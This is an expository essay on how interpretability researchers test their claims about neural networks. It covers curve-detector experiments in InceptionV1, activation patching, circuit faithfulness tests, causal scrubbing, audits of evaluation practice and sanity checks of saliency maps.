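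The optimized image doesn't isolate the curve. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), who studied these neurons in detail in *Curve Detectors*, point out that the images also show contrasting colours on either side of the curve and short lines perpendicular to it. They call the short lines "combing" and offer several possible explanations without clearly favouring one. For example, curves in photographs may often have such lines, like the marks on the rim of a clock, or the lines may be a by-product of how the circuit works. Optimization changed the curve, the colours and the short lines together, so it can't show how much each contributes to the neuron's response. To find out, a researcher has to change only the curve, which synthetic images allow. They are therefore better evidence for this particular causal claim than feature visualization.

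Feature visualization is still useful for ruling out other explanations. In Olah's talk, the photographs that most activate one neuron show dogs' heads, but the neuron might be detecting only snouts or fur. The image optimized to activate the neuron contains eyes, a snout and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that the neuron responds to the combination.

Optimized and drawn images don't show how a neuron affects the network's answer. A network could contain an excellent curve detector but barely use it. The outgoing weights can provide evidence against this, but only an experiment that changes the neuron's activation or weights can measure how much the answer depends on the neuron.

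### What the curve experiments found

*Curve Detectors* divides the claim that a neuron detects curves into four parts. The neuron should respond to curves rather than to something that often appears with them. It should respond to many kinds of curve and have no important second function, and the family of such neurons should cover every orientation. These claims need different evidence, and the article is most convincing where it treats them separately.

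Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the neurons show clocks, which was a problem for the first claim. To find out what in a photograph activated the neuron, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the layer below by its weight, then made a single feature visualization of all these contributions. For the clocks, it showed the curve of the rim.

The same neuron is active at only 11% of image positions, and usually weakly. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. He labelled each one as a curve in the neuron's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, an unrelated image or a curve in an opposing orientation. The labels matched different ranges of activation well. Clear curves produced strong activations, while curves in opposing orientations pushed the neuron's total input furthest below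 zero.

Weak activations were harder to interpret. They are so much more common than strong ones that most of the images in which the neuron is active at all may contain no obvious curve. The researchers argued that a count of images gives weak activations too much importance, and weighted each activation by its size:

contribution to the average = activation × how often it occurs

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 9% of cases, 500 in 1% and zero otherwise. The rare strong activations contribute 5 to the average, and the more common weak ones only 0.9. Measured by contribution to the average, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the real neuron's activity. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Many of the patches labelled as unrelated contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and after hundreds of images he had begun to see afterimages.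 The researchers concluded that the neuron was better than a person at finding curves in these cases.

That may be true, but it makes the claim harder to refute. When a label didn't match the neuron's response, the researchers consulted a picture built from the contributions of lower neurons. The most important of these lower neurons detect lines and curves, so the picture is likely to contain curves. Labels from a second person would have helped, especially because the only labeller was an author who knew the hypothesis.

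Drawn images avoid this difficulty because the researcher knows exactly what is in them. Cammarata and colleagues varied the orientation and radius of simple curves and recorded each neuron's activation. Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Angles produced weaker responses, and as the researchers gradually rounded an angle into a curve, the maximum response rose. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. These results support the claim that the neurons respond to curvature and not merely to edges at a suitable angle, though they do respond weakly to edges. But barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius could shift an activation by several standard deviations, which the researchers took as a sign that the detectors are fragile.

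The claim about the family has needed the most correction. As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded and its neighbour's grew, but there were gaps in the range of orientations. They suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, helped to fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same layers with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols:

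x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations at one position, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction in the layer, and each f(x) is that feature's strength. A penalty during training keeps most strengths at zero. Gorton found curve features that closely matched the known neurons and others that filled the gaps. One double curve neuron split mainly into a left curve, a right curve and a remaining double curve. With a stronger penalty, the double curve shrank and the two single curves grew, so the double curve may partly be an artefact of the autoencoder.

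Gorton's findings fit the suspicion in *Zoom In* that networks spread some features over several neurons. They also show that careful experiments on individual neurons can miss parts of a family of features because the neurons are the wrong units. Gorton described the paper as an early report with examples rather than a systematic survey. Gorton tested the new features with optimized images, photographs and drawings, which show what activates a feature but don't measure its effect on the network's answers.

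Choosing a name for a feature takes judgement, even after many experiments. *Curve Detectors* describes a neuron in the next layer that appears to detect upward-facing curves but also shows some puzzling activity at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers thought "tilted 3D circle detector" was a better description than "curve detector", but acknowledged that interpretation can be subjective here. Further experiments could establish which images activate the neuron and what it affects, but not whether "cup", "circle" or "curve" is the most helpful word for a reader.

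### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The strongest of the seven arguments begins with the weights. Each curve detector receives input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions in the layer below. For a lower neuron that detects smaller curves in the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve across the grid, with small negative or zero weights around it. A short piece of curve in the right orientation therefore raises the detector's activation at each point along that curve. Lower neurons with the opposite orientation reduce it. The next curve detector in the family has much the same pattern of weights, rotated.

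*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach to trace the curve detectors' whole pathway back to the first layer. Filters that detect edges combine into rough lines, these combine into lines and early curves, and those combine into the curve detectors. This account has gaps. The published weights merge two successive steps of the calculation and leave out the point between them where negative values become zero, and *Zoom In* concedes that there are many smaller weights whose role nobody understands.

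To test the account, the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network from their description. Olah said in his talk that they rebuilt hundreds of neurons across five layers. They then showed drawn curves of many orientations and radii to both this network and the original. The handmade detectors responded much as the originals did, but lacked their tolerance of different colours and textures.

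This is a demanding test because a vague description would not tell anyone which numbers to write. If the researchers had misunderstood how lines become curves, the handmade network would probably have failed. Rabiza concludes that their account accurately reflects how the curve circuit is organized. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the method they described is sufficient to detect drawn curves about as InceptionV1 does. InceptionV1 might use a different method, just as two programs can sort a list into the same order in different ways, and it might also use some of the small weights that the handmade version leaves out.

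In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. There is some reason to consider the handmade circuit explanatorily faithful, because the researchers modelled its layers and families of neurons on those of InceptionV1. However, its published comparison of curve detectors concerns the circuit's outputs. A stronger test would replace the original neurons with the handmade ones and check whether InceptionV1 still classified photographs correctly.

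Other researchers have since found a similar circuit in a transformer, a network with a very different design from InceptionV1, so a shared design does not explain the similarity. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes line detectors that combine into a curve detector, which then combines with more line detectors to form a more complex one. This makes the account of InceptionV1 more plausible, but it is a single example and does not show how often such circuits occur.

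Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten neurons in a week, but spent months on them. In his talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and added that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network. The researchers argued that the basic function of a family is usually clear at a glance from optimized images and photographs. If so, the months of experiments mainly showed that these quick judgments are reliable, and ten of the easiest neurons are a small sample for that conclusion.

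### From weights to activations

Experiments that change activations inside a network became the expected evidence in language-model research, but mostly after visualization and circuits researchers had begun to diverge. The work on causal mediation appeared in April 2020, a month after *Zoom In*. Causal tracing followed in February 2022, the best-known language-model circuit in November 2022, and causal scrubbing that December. When Olah and colleagues proposed natural science as a model for interpretability research, they were broadly committed to falsifiable claims and used varied arguments, but they had no agreed test.

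Language models also required different experiments. In InceptionV1, a weight always connects the same relative positions in an image. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Which words a head copies from depends on the sentence. Researchers therefore can't tell from the weights alone which connections matter for a given sentence, so they change the model's activations while it processes that sentence.

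*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a method from statistics. A mediator is something through which a cause has part of its effect. For example, a training course may raise people's wages directly, by making them better at their jobs, or indirectly, by giving them a certificate that employers like. The certificate is a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators and studied how gender bias passes through them.

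For example, a model may continue "The nurse said that" with "she" more readily than with "he". Let Y stand for the strength of its preference. A researcher can replace "nurse" with "man" and measure how much Y changes in total. To measure the part that passes through one neuron, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the sentence but gives the neuron the activation it would have had with "man". In simplified form:

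total effect = Y(man) − Y(nurse)

indirect effect = Y(nurse, with the neuron set as for man) − Y(nurse)

The direct effect is the effect that remains when the word changes but the neuron keeps its original activation. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried most of the gender bias, and that components could strengthen or weaken each other's effects. They had criticized most earlier methods for examining only a model's structure or only its predictions. Their experiment connects the two by changing one component and measuring the effect on the prediction.

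### Activation patching

Measuring the indirect effect is an example of activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measuring the change in output. It usually involves three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were at the station. Tom gave a ticket to", which it should continue with "Anna". In the corrupted run, the second "Tom" becomes "Anna", so the right continuation is "Tom". In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence, but the researcher replaces one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the clean run.

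The usual measure is based on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Researchers subtract the logit for "Tom" from the logit for "Anna" and compare the difference across the runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. Patching the single activation restored three quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can be negative or exceed 1.

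Two components can both score 0.75, for instance if one passes its information to the other, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the calculation takes place in a component. The score also depends on the choice of corrupted sentence. The two sentences here contain the same names and differ only in which name is repeated, so the patch can reveal components that track the repetition but not those that recognize "Anna" as a name.

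Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to study how a language model recalls facts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", so that it no longer gave the right answer. Next they restored the original activation at one word and one layer, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. They repeated this for every word and layer to map where restoration helped. It helped most in the middle layers at the last word of the subject and in late layers at the end of the phrase. The researchers took the first area to be where the model retrieves the fact, though whether such a map helps anyone edit the fact is a separate question.

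### Necessity and sufficiency

Putting a component's clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether its information is sufficient to restore the answer, given everything else in the corrupted run. Putting its corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the correct information from that component is necessary for the model to give the answer. Setting the activation to zero, or replacing it with its average, also tests necessity.

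The two tests can give different results. In the same example, suppose the researcher puts the corrupted activation into the clean run and the logit difference falls only from 3 to 2.6. The patch has removed 0.4 of a gap of 4, or 10%, although patching the same component in the other direction restored 75%. A second component carrying the same information could explain this, since either one would be enough and neither would be necessary while the other was working. If two components are both required, removing either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one achieves nothing.

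A single experiment can miss an important component or make it look more important than it is. Patching reliably measures what one change did in one setting, but is a less reliable guide to what the component does in general. Researchers have found cases in which the results misled them.

### Testing a whole circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) extended these tests from single components to a whole circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass this on and direct attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining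 name to the output.

To judge the circuit, they needed to run it without the rest of the model, so they replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences with three different names. This keeps general information about the form of the sentence but removes information about which name is repeated. They then proposed three criteria. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit alone.

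The first criterion is behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the circuit should perform about as well as the model, with F(C) close to F(M). Wang and colleagues found that their circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness requires that the circuit include everything in the model that matters for the task. Good performance is not enough to show this. Suppose, in an invented case, that heads A and B can each supply the answer. The model has a logit difference of 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, because it also scores 3. But if a researcher removes A from both, the circuit falls to 0 while the model, which still has B, stays at 3. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit and the model to remain similar after the removal of any set K of the circuit's components:

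F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K), for every K in C

Minimality means that the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. In the invented case, the complete circuit contains both A and B. Removing B alone has no effect, so a simple necessity test would discard it. But after the removal of A, removing B lowers the score from 3 to 0. The criterion asks for some such situation for each component v:

F(C without K) differs clearly from F(C without K and v), for some K in C

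Without minimality, a researcher could satisfy the other two criteria by calling the whole model the circuit.

The invented heads resemble ones that Wang and colleagues found. When the researchers removed the main heads that copy the name, other heads that had contributed little took over part of the work. The researchers included these backup heads in the circuit. The circuit performed well when they removed random sets of components, but it diverged considerably from the model when they searched for the sets that would cause the largest differences. They concluded that their account was still incomplete. Others have since re-tested this circuit and similar ones statistically. The criteria were useful partly because they exposed gaps that the 87% figure alone would not have shown.

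However, they do not test the description attached to each part. A circuit could contain the right heads even if the researchers were wrong about what those heads do. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, addresses this problem with a method that starts from a precise hypothesis about what information each component uses. The researcher then replaces the component's activation with one from another input, chosen so that if the hypothesis is right, the swap should make no difference.

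Suppose the hypothesis is that a head transmits only which name is repeated. The researcher can replace its activation with one from any other sentence that repeats the same name, even if the setting, the verb and the other name are different. For components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any sentence. The researcher makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the model's original performance remains. If the head also transmits the repeated name's position, and later components rely on this, performance should fall and the hypothesis would fail the test, even though it named the right head.

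Causal scrubbing comes closer than the earlier methods to what *Zoom In* had called for, because the hypothesis determines in advance which changes should matter. But the test is only as strict as the hypothesis. A hypothesis that every component depends on every detail of the input allows no replacements, so the model's performance cannot fall and the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing. A good score is impressive only if the hypothesis permits many replacements, and so rules out a great deal about how the model works.

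## How far each community met its own standard

Several teams have reviewed the evidence in published papers from both communities. The standard in visualization was a controlled comparison with users, but few papers measured how well anyone performed with a tool. Circuits researchers did run the causal tests on networks that their standard required, at least once they had moved on to language models, but they often claimed more than the results supported.

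### What visualization papers measured

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, studied visualization tools for machine learning. They started with 259 papers published between 2010 and 2020, taken from an earlier survey, and added 155 from 2020 to 2022 by searching the same journals and conferences for keywords. They kept papers that presented an interactive visualization, stated its design goals, explained how people could use it to change some part of a machine-learning system, and evaluated it in some way. Seventy-six papers met these conditions, and the researchers analysed 52 of them, including the one on Summit.

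| Evidence | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Case study | 52 (100%) |
| Users' opinions | 34 (65.4%) |
| Measured or described effect on the model or its training | 19 (36.5%) |
| Inspection of the tool's own output | 16 (30.8%) |
| Speed or quality of an algorithm | 10 (19.2%) |
| Users' measured performance | 8 (15.4%) |

A paper can appear in several rows. "Case study" covers experts working with the tool, sometimes alongside its makers, but also stories in which the authors made up both the users and their discoveries. Eight papers measured performance, but probably fewer compared users with and without a tool. One of the eight instead used logs from an expert case study to track how much the accuracy of data labels improved as the work went on.

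The 19 papers that reported an effect on the model provide better evidence than the case studies alone. The tools were supposed to help people improve models, and in these papers someone made a change and the researchers reported its effect, usually on the model's accuracy or error. In one case, an expert added a standard component called batch normalization to an image network and retrained it, which lowered the error by 9%. This shows that the expert's idea worked, but the expert might have had the idea without the tool, since batch normalization is a common remedy.

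Subramonyam and Hullman selected papers that promised to help people change a model, so measured effects on the model are probably more common in their sample than elsewhere. They left out papers about trust and fairness among people who use a model's outputs. Such papers may be more likely to include experiments with lay participants, so user studies may be underrepresented in the sample. They both read five papers at the start and divided the rest between them, so the classification of each remaining paper depends on one reader. They did not claim that the sample was comprehensive.

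Subramonyam and Hullman were also concerned about who the experts were. In several papers, the same few people helped design a tool and then judged it, and in three, the authors served as the experts when working out what users needed. Many researchers demonstrated their tools on famous datasets and counted it a success when the tool revealed a pattern that others had already reported. Subramonyam and Hullman likened such a demonstration to an existence proof. It shows that a tool can seem helpful at least once, but showing that it improves people's work requires more cases and a baseline.

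Khayat, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019) found much the same pattern in visual analytics as a whole. *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* covers papers from the 2017 and 2018 meetings of VAST, the field's main conference, excluding those with no evaluation or only an illustrative usage scenario. The remaining 82 papers contained 182 evaluations, 81 of which involved no human subjects.

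Of the 81 evaluations, 31 did not need participants, because researchers were analysing or measuring an algorithm's performance, as Munzner's model recommends at the algorithm level. In the other 50, researchers checked a design against a list of requirements without asking anyone to use it. These inspections are weaker evidence that a tool is useful, because the judgement is subjective and the list may omit something users need.

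Of the 101 evaluations with people, 67 were case studies and 17 collected opinions on a numerical scale. Only 14 measured how well people performed, and three counted the insights they reached. The performance measurements came from at most 17% of the 82 papers, which is close to the 15% that Subramonyam and Hullman found. The agreement is reassuring because the samples and readers were different, though both teams based their categories on those of Lam and colleagues and Isenberg and colleagues. Khayat and colleagues suggested that case studies and inspections were popular because they are easier to carry out.

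Newer visualization research still has gaps in evaluation, according to *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 48 papers on systems that let people work with visualizations through a language model. These systems help people explore data and do not explain networks, so the review is only indirect evidence about interpretability tools.

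### Counting user studies in explainable AI

Most research on explaining AI systems comes from neither of the two communities, and much of it has no user studies at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. They searched these for phrases that suggested tests with people, which left 253. After reading those, they excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation with people. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

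This percentage is a poor estimate of how common user studies are. A paper reached the final stage only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so an abstract containing "a user study with 200 participants" would not have counted unless it also contained a listed phrase. A paper that described its user study only in the main text would not have counted either. The researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their total is also very broad, because a paper could qualify by mentioning explainable AI in its abstract, even if it proposed no new explanation method.

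Suh and colleagues acknowledged that their search was imprecise, but argued that even a tenfold error would raise the proportion only to 7%. The error may be larger. They cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which Nauta and colleagues found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence and one in five evaluated explanations with users, almost 30 times the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from the choice of papers, since leading conferences can be more demanding than the average publication in Scopus. Smaller surveys cited by Suh and colleagues also vary widely. One found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, and another found no empirical testing in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop.

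Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is the better guide to what researchers at the leading conferences did. By that figure, visualization researchers consulted people far more often than machine-learning researchers, since about two thirds of the papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's sample reported users' opinions. It is less clear that they measured performance more often. The one in five includes any evaluation with users, so it can't be compared directly with the 15% of visualization papers that measured performance.

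A user study does not guarantee good evidence either. Of the 128 papers that tested explanations with people, 13 did not report how many took part. Some asked participants only whether they found a method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

### Strict tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., NeurIPS 2024) tested how well six published circuits meet the circuits researchers' own standard. All six had already served as benchmarks for programs that search for circuits automatically.

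Researchers had discovered four of the circuits in trained language models. Two of these were in GPT-2 small. The one Wang and colleagues found completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the other handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1673 to the year 16", where the next two digits should be higher than 73. The other two came from much smaller models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, so that after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it produces "ley", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two of the six circuits were synthetic. Their makers had compiled short programs into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit was known in advance.

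Shi and colleagues treated a circuit as a set of connections between a model's components. They based statistical tests on three ideals much like the faithfulness, completeness and minimality of Wang and colleagues.

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each input. If the two are equally good, each should beat the other about half the time. With the tolerance that the researchers chose, the circuit passes unless the data contradict this statement:

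|P(circuit scores higher than model) − 0.5| < 0.1

A circuit that outscores the model on 480 of 1,000 inputs would pass, and one that does so on 150 would fail. The test doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every input fails, while one that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half passes.

For the independence test, the researchers knock out the circuit and run the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remainder's scores should be independent of the full model's scores on the same inputs. The researchers measure how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then shuffle the pairs many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. If the real pairs show clearly more dependence than the shuffled ones, some of the relevant information must lie outside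 the circuit.

The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit could do without. The importance of a connection is the average change in the circuit's score when the researchers remove it:

importance = average of |score with the connection − score without it|

Some change is likely even for a useless connection, so the test needs a baseline. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, assuming these were irrelevant, and measured the importance of one connection from each path. They did this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. Each connection in the original circuit should matter more than at least 90% of these random ones. The circuit fails if even one connection clearly falls short of this after correcting for testing many at once.

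| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object ("Mary") | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. Of the other circuits, the only two that passed any test came from the small models, and the two from GPT-2 small failed every test.

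Failures are more informative than passes because the null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass simply because the evidence against it is weak. The same problem arises when a small user study finds no significant difference between two tools. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

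They also ran more lenient tests, which compared the discovered circuits with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than knocking out an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model. So the circuits had captured something real about how the models work. But the researchers could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how closely either circuit matched the model.

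For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing activations with those from an altered sentence did less damage when applied to the entire model than to the circuit alone. This didn't happen when the researchers set activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit, a common kind of evidence, can't establish by itself that the circuit is a good one.

Despite these results, circuits researchers had at least partly followed their own standard. Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit with interventions and reported that it was incomplete, which Shi and colleagues confirmed with a different method. Olah and colleagues had asked for claims that experiments could refute, and the circuits were specific enough for another team to test. But the strict claim, that a small circuit does all of a model's work on a task and contains nothing else, did not hold for any of the four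 circuits found in trained models.

### Causal claims and unstated assumptions

Even a well-run intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. For example, a researcher who concludes from activation patching that a model normally relies on a component must assume that the patch did not activate a usually dormant parallel pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these identification assumptions, a term from econometrics, where researchers are expected to state them when they claim a causal effect.

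Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods. None had a section on its identification assumptions. Six discussed some of them and four stated none. Five papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what else had to be true, and three more partly did so. The other two kept the measure and the assumptions apart, and both were mainly about how such measures can fail.

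The audit identifies a real weakness, but its figures should be read with caution. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them all. Counting a missing section against a paper is also strict, since researchers can explain an assumption wherever it becomes relevant. At least one classification seems too harsh. Lin and Liu recorded no test that could have counted against the claims in the paper by Wang and colleagues, but its completeness test did.

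In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people worked independently and again recorded no dedicated sections. However, they had only the abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not tell whether the main text contained one. They also found that a measure had replaced stated assumptions in 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The two agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions.

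Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Position*, compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. The lowest rung is about association, such as whether an activation tends to be high when a model refuses a request. The middle rung is about intervention, such as whether changing the activation makes refusals more common. The highest rung is about counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the activation had been different.

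Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording, and recorded a gap when the wording was on a higher rung. Activation patching, for example, is on the middle rung. If researchers said they had used it to find "the circuit" for a task, the wording went on the top rung, because "the" can imply that no other circuit could perform the task. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the method supported.

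This percentage depends heavily on the classifier. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced the main set of classifications under human supervision. When seven language models repeated the work with the same instructions, the proportion of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. All seven models agreed on fewer than half of the claims when classifying whether there was a gap. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly because the model had recorded the wrong location in the paper.

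The classification also depends on how a few common verbs are interpreted. The instructions placed "encodes" on the top rung, although Joshi and colleagues noted that researchers often use it to mean only that a property can be read from the activations. Their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, the lowest rung. They said the result measures how readers could misunderstand the claims, and warned against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

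Of the 186 claims, 150, or about four in five, rested on an intervention such as patching, removing a component or adding a direction to the activations, which is the type of evidence circuits researchers said they wanted. The sample was not random, and the language models may have misclassified some methods, though they agreed more often about methods than about wording. Only about one in six of the visualization papers measured users' performance. The first figure is a share of claims and the second a share of papers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that circuits researchers came closer to their own standard.

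### Expert judgement in both communities

That comparison applies mainly to work on language models. None of the three audits of circuits research covers the Distill articles on InceptionV1, which appeared when the two communities were supposedly pursuing different kinds of evidence. One of those articles, *Zoom In*, gave seven arguments for curve detectors. None of the seven involved an intervention inside the network, and they relied largely on the authors' own reading of images and weights.

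Visualization researchers similarly relied on experts. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers usually treated an insight as valid because an expert had reached it while using the tool. Researchers often quoted the expert's comments as support, but seldom asked even the expert to assess the finding separately. In one of the exceptions, researchers checked whether what a user had noticed about an image network also held for other inputs or for a network with a different design. This is close to the evidence that circuits researchers asked for.

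In both communities, a specialist often looked at pictures of what a network responds to and decided what they meant. Visualization researchers usually gave this task to prospective users and took a plausible discovery as evidence that the tool was useful, whereas circuits researchers usually interpreted the pictures themselves and took the same kind of discovery as evidence about the network. Both conclusions need a further test before they can be relied on.

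## Explanations that pass a test and still misdescribe the network

A false explanation can pass a test. People may find it convincing for reasons unrelated to the network, or an experiment may change the network's output exactly as predicted, but through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Researchers have documented both kinds of failure, sometimes in methods they helped invent.

### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

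If a saliency map shows what a trained network relies on, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1. They replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. At each stage they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing.

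Maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation works back from the class score to the pixels, as the plain gradient does, but sets negative values to zero on the way. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the test.

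In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Networks trained on these labels could only memorize them. Their predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but were no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted this as a sensible explanation.

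Some methods gave mixed results because they multiply each pixel by its gradient, or do something close to it:

map value = pixel value × gradient

In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product of pixel value and gradient is zero there whatever the gradient. The digit therefore stands out even if the gradients come from a random network. In maps of a photographed bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several stages of randomization. But brightness alone doesn't show the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The signs stopped resembling the original ones almost as soon as the researchers had randomized the top layers.

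Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained network. Its output looked much like some of the saliency maps. The researchers warned that people who see the right object outlined may take it as confirmation that the network relied on that object.

A map that is the same for trained and untrained networks fails the test and can't help anyone debug the trained one. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Adebayo and colleagues did not intend their results as a verdict on existing methods, and a later reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the results depend on the images. Its tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave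 visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation may have done badly on ordinary photographs partly because they often contain one main object, which any method would outline.

### People reading saliency maps

Researchers usually don't know what the correct saliency map would look like. For *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) therefore made images for which they could find out roughly what the network relied on. They printed a one-word caption at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on different versions of these images. In one version the caption always matched the picture, and in the others a random word replaced it in a fixed share of cases. They then tested the networks on images without captions. If a network remained accurate, it had been using the picture. For cabs, all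 four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

The researchers recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them saliency maps made with two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The maps came from two of the networks, one whose captions always matched and one whose captions were always random. Each person completed six tasks about one network, covering three classes and both methods. In each task, they looked at four images with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network and how confident they were in their answers.

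People using the saliency maps got the right answer 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. With 300 judgements, chance could easily shift this figure by about six points either way, so the maps may have helped slightly or not at all. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one saliency method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. Three of the researchers, Kim, Wattenberg and Viégas, had helped invent SmoothGrad.

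Neither standard would have been enough on its own here. Confidence ratings would not have revealed the problem, and the researchers could tell which answers were correct only because they had tested the networks separately. The result doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or people misread them. It also doesn't show that people would do better with the researchers' own method, TCAV, which measures how often moving a network's activations towards a concept such as "striped" would raise a class score. Kim and colleagues compared TCAV's scores directly with the correct answers and didn't ask participants to use them.

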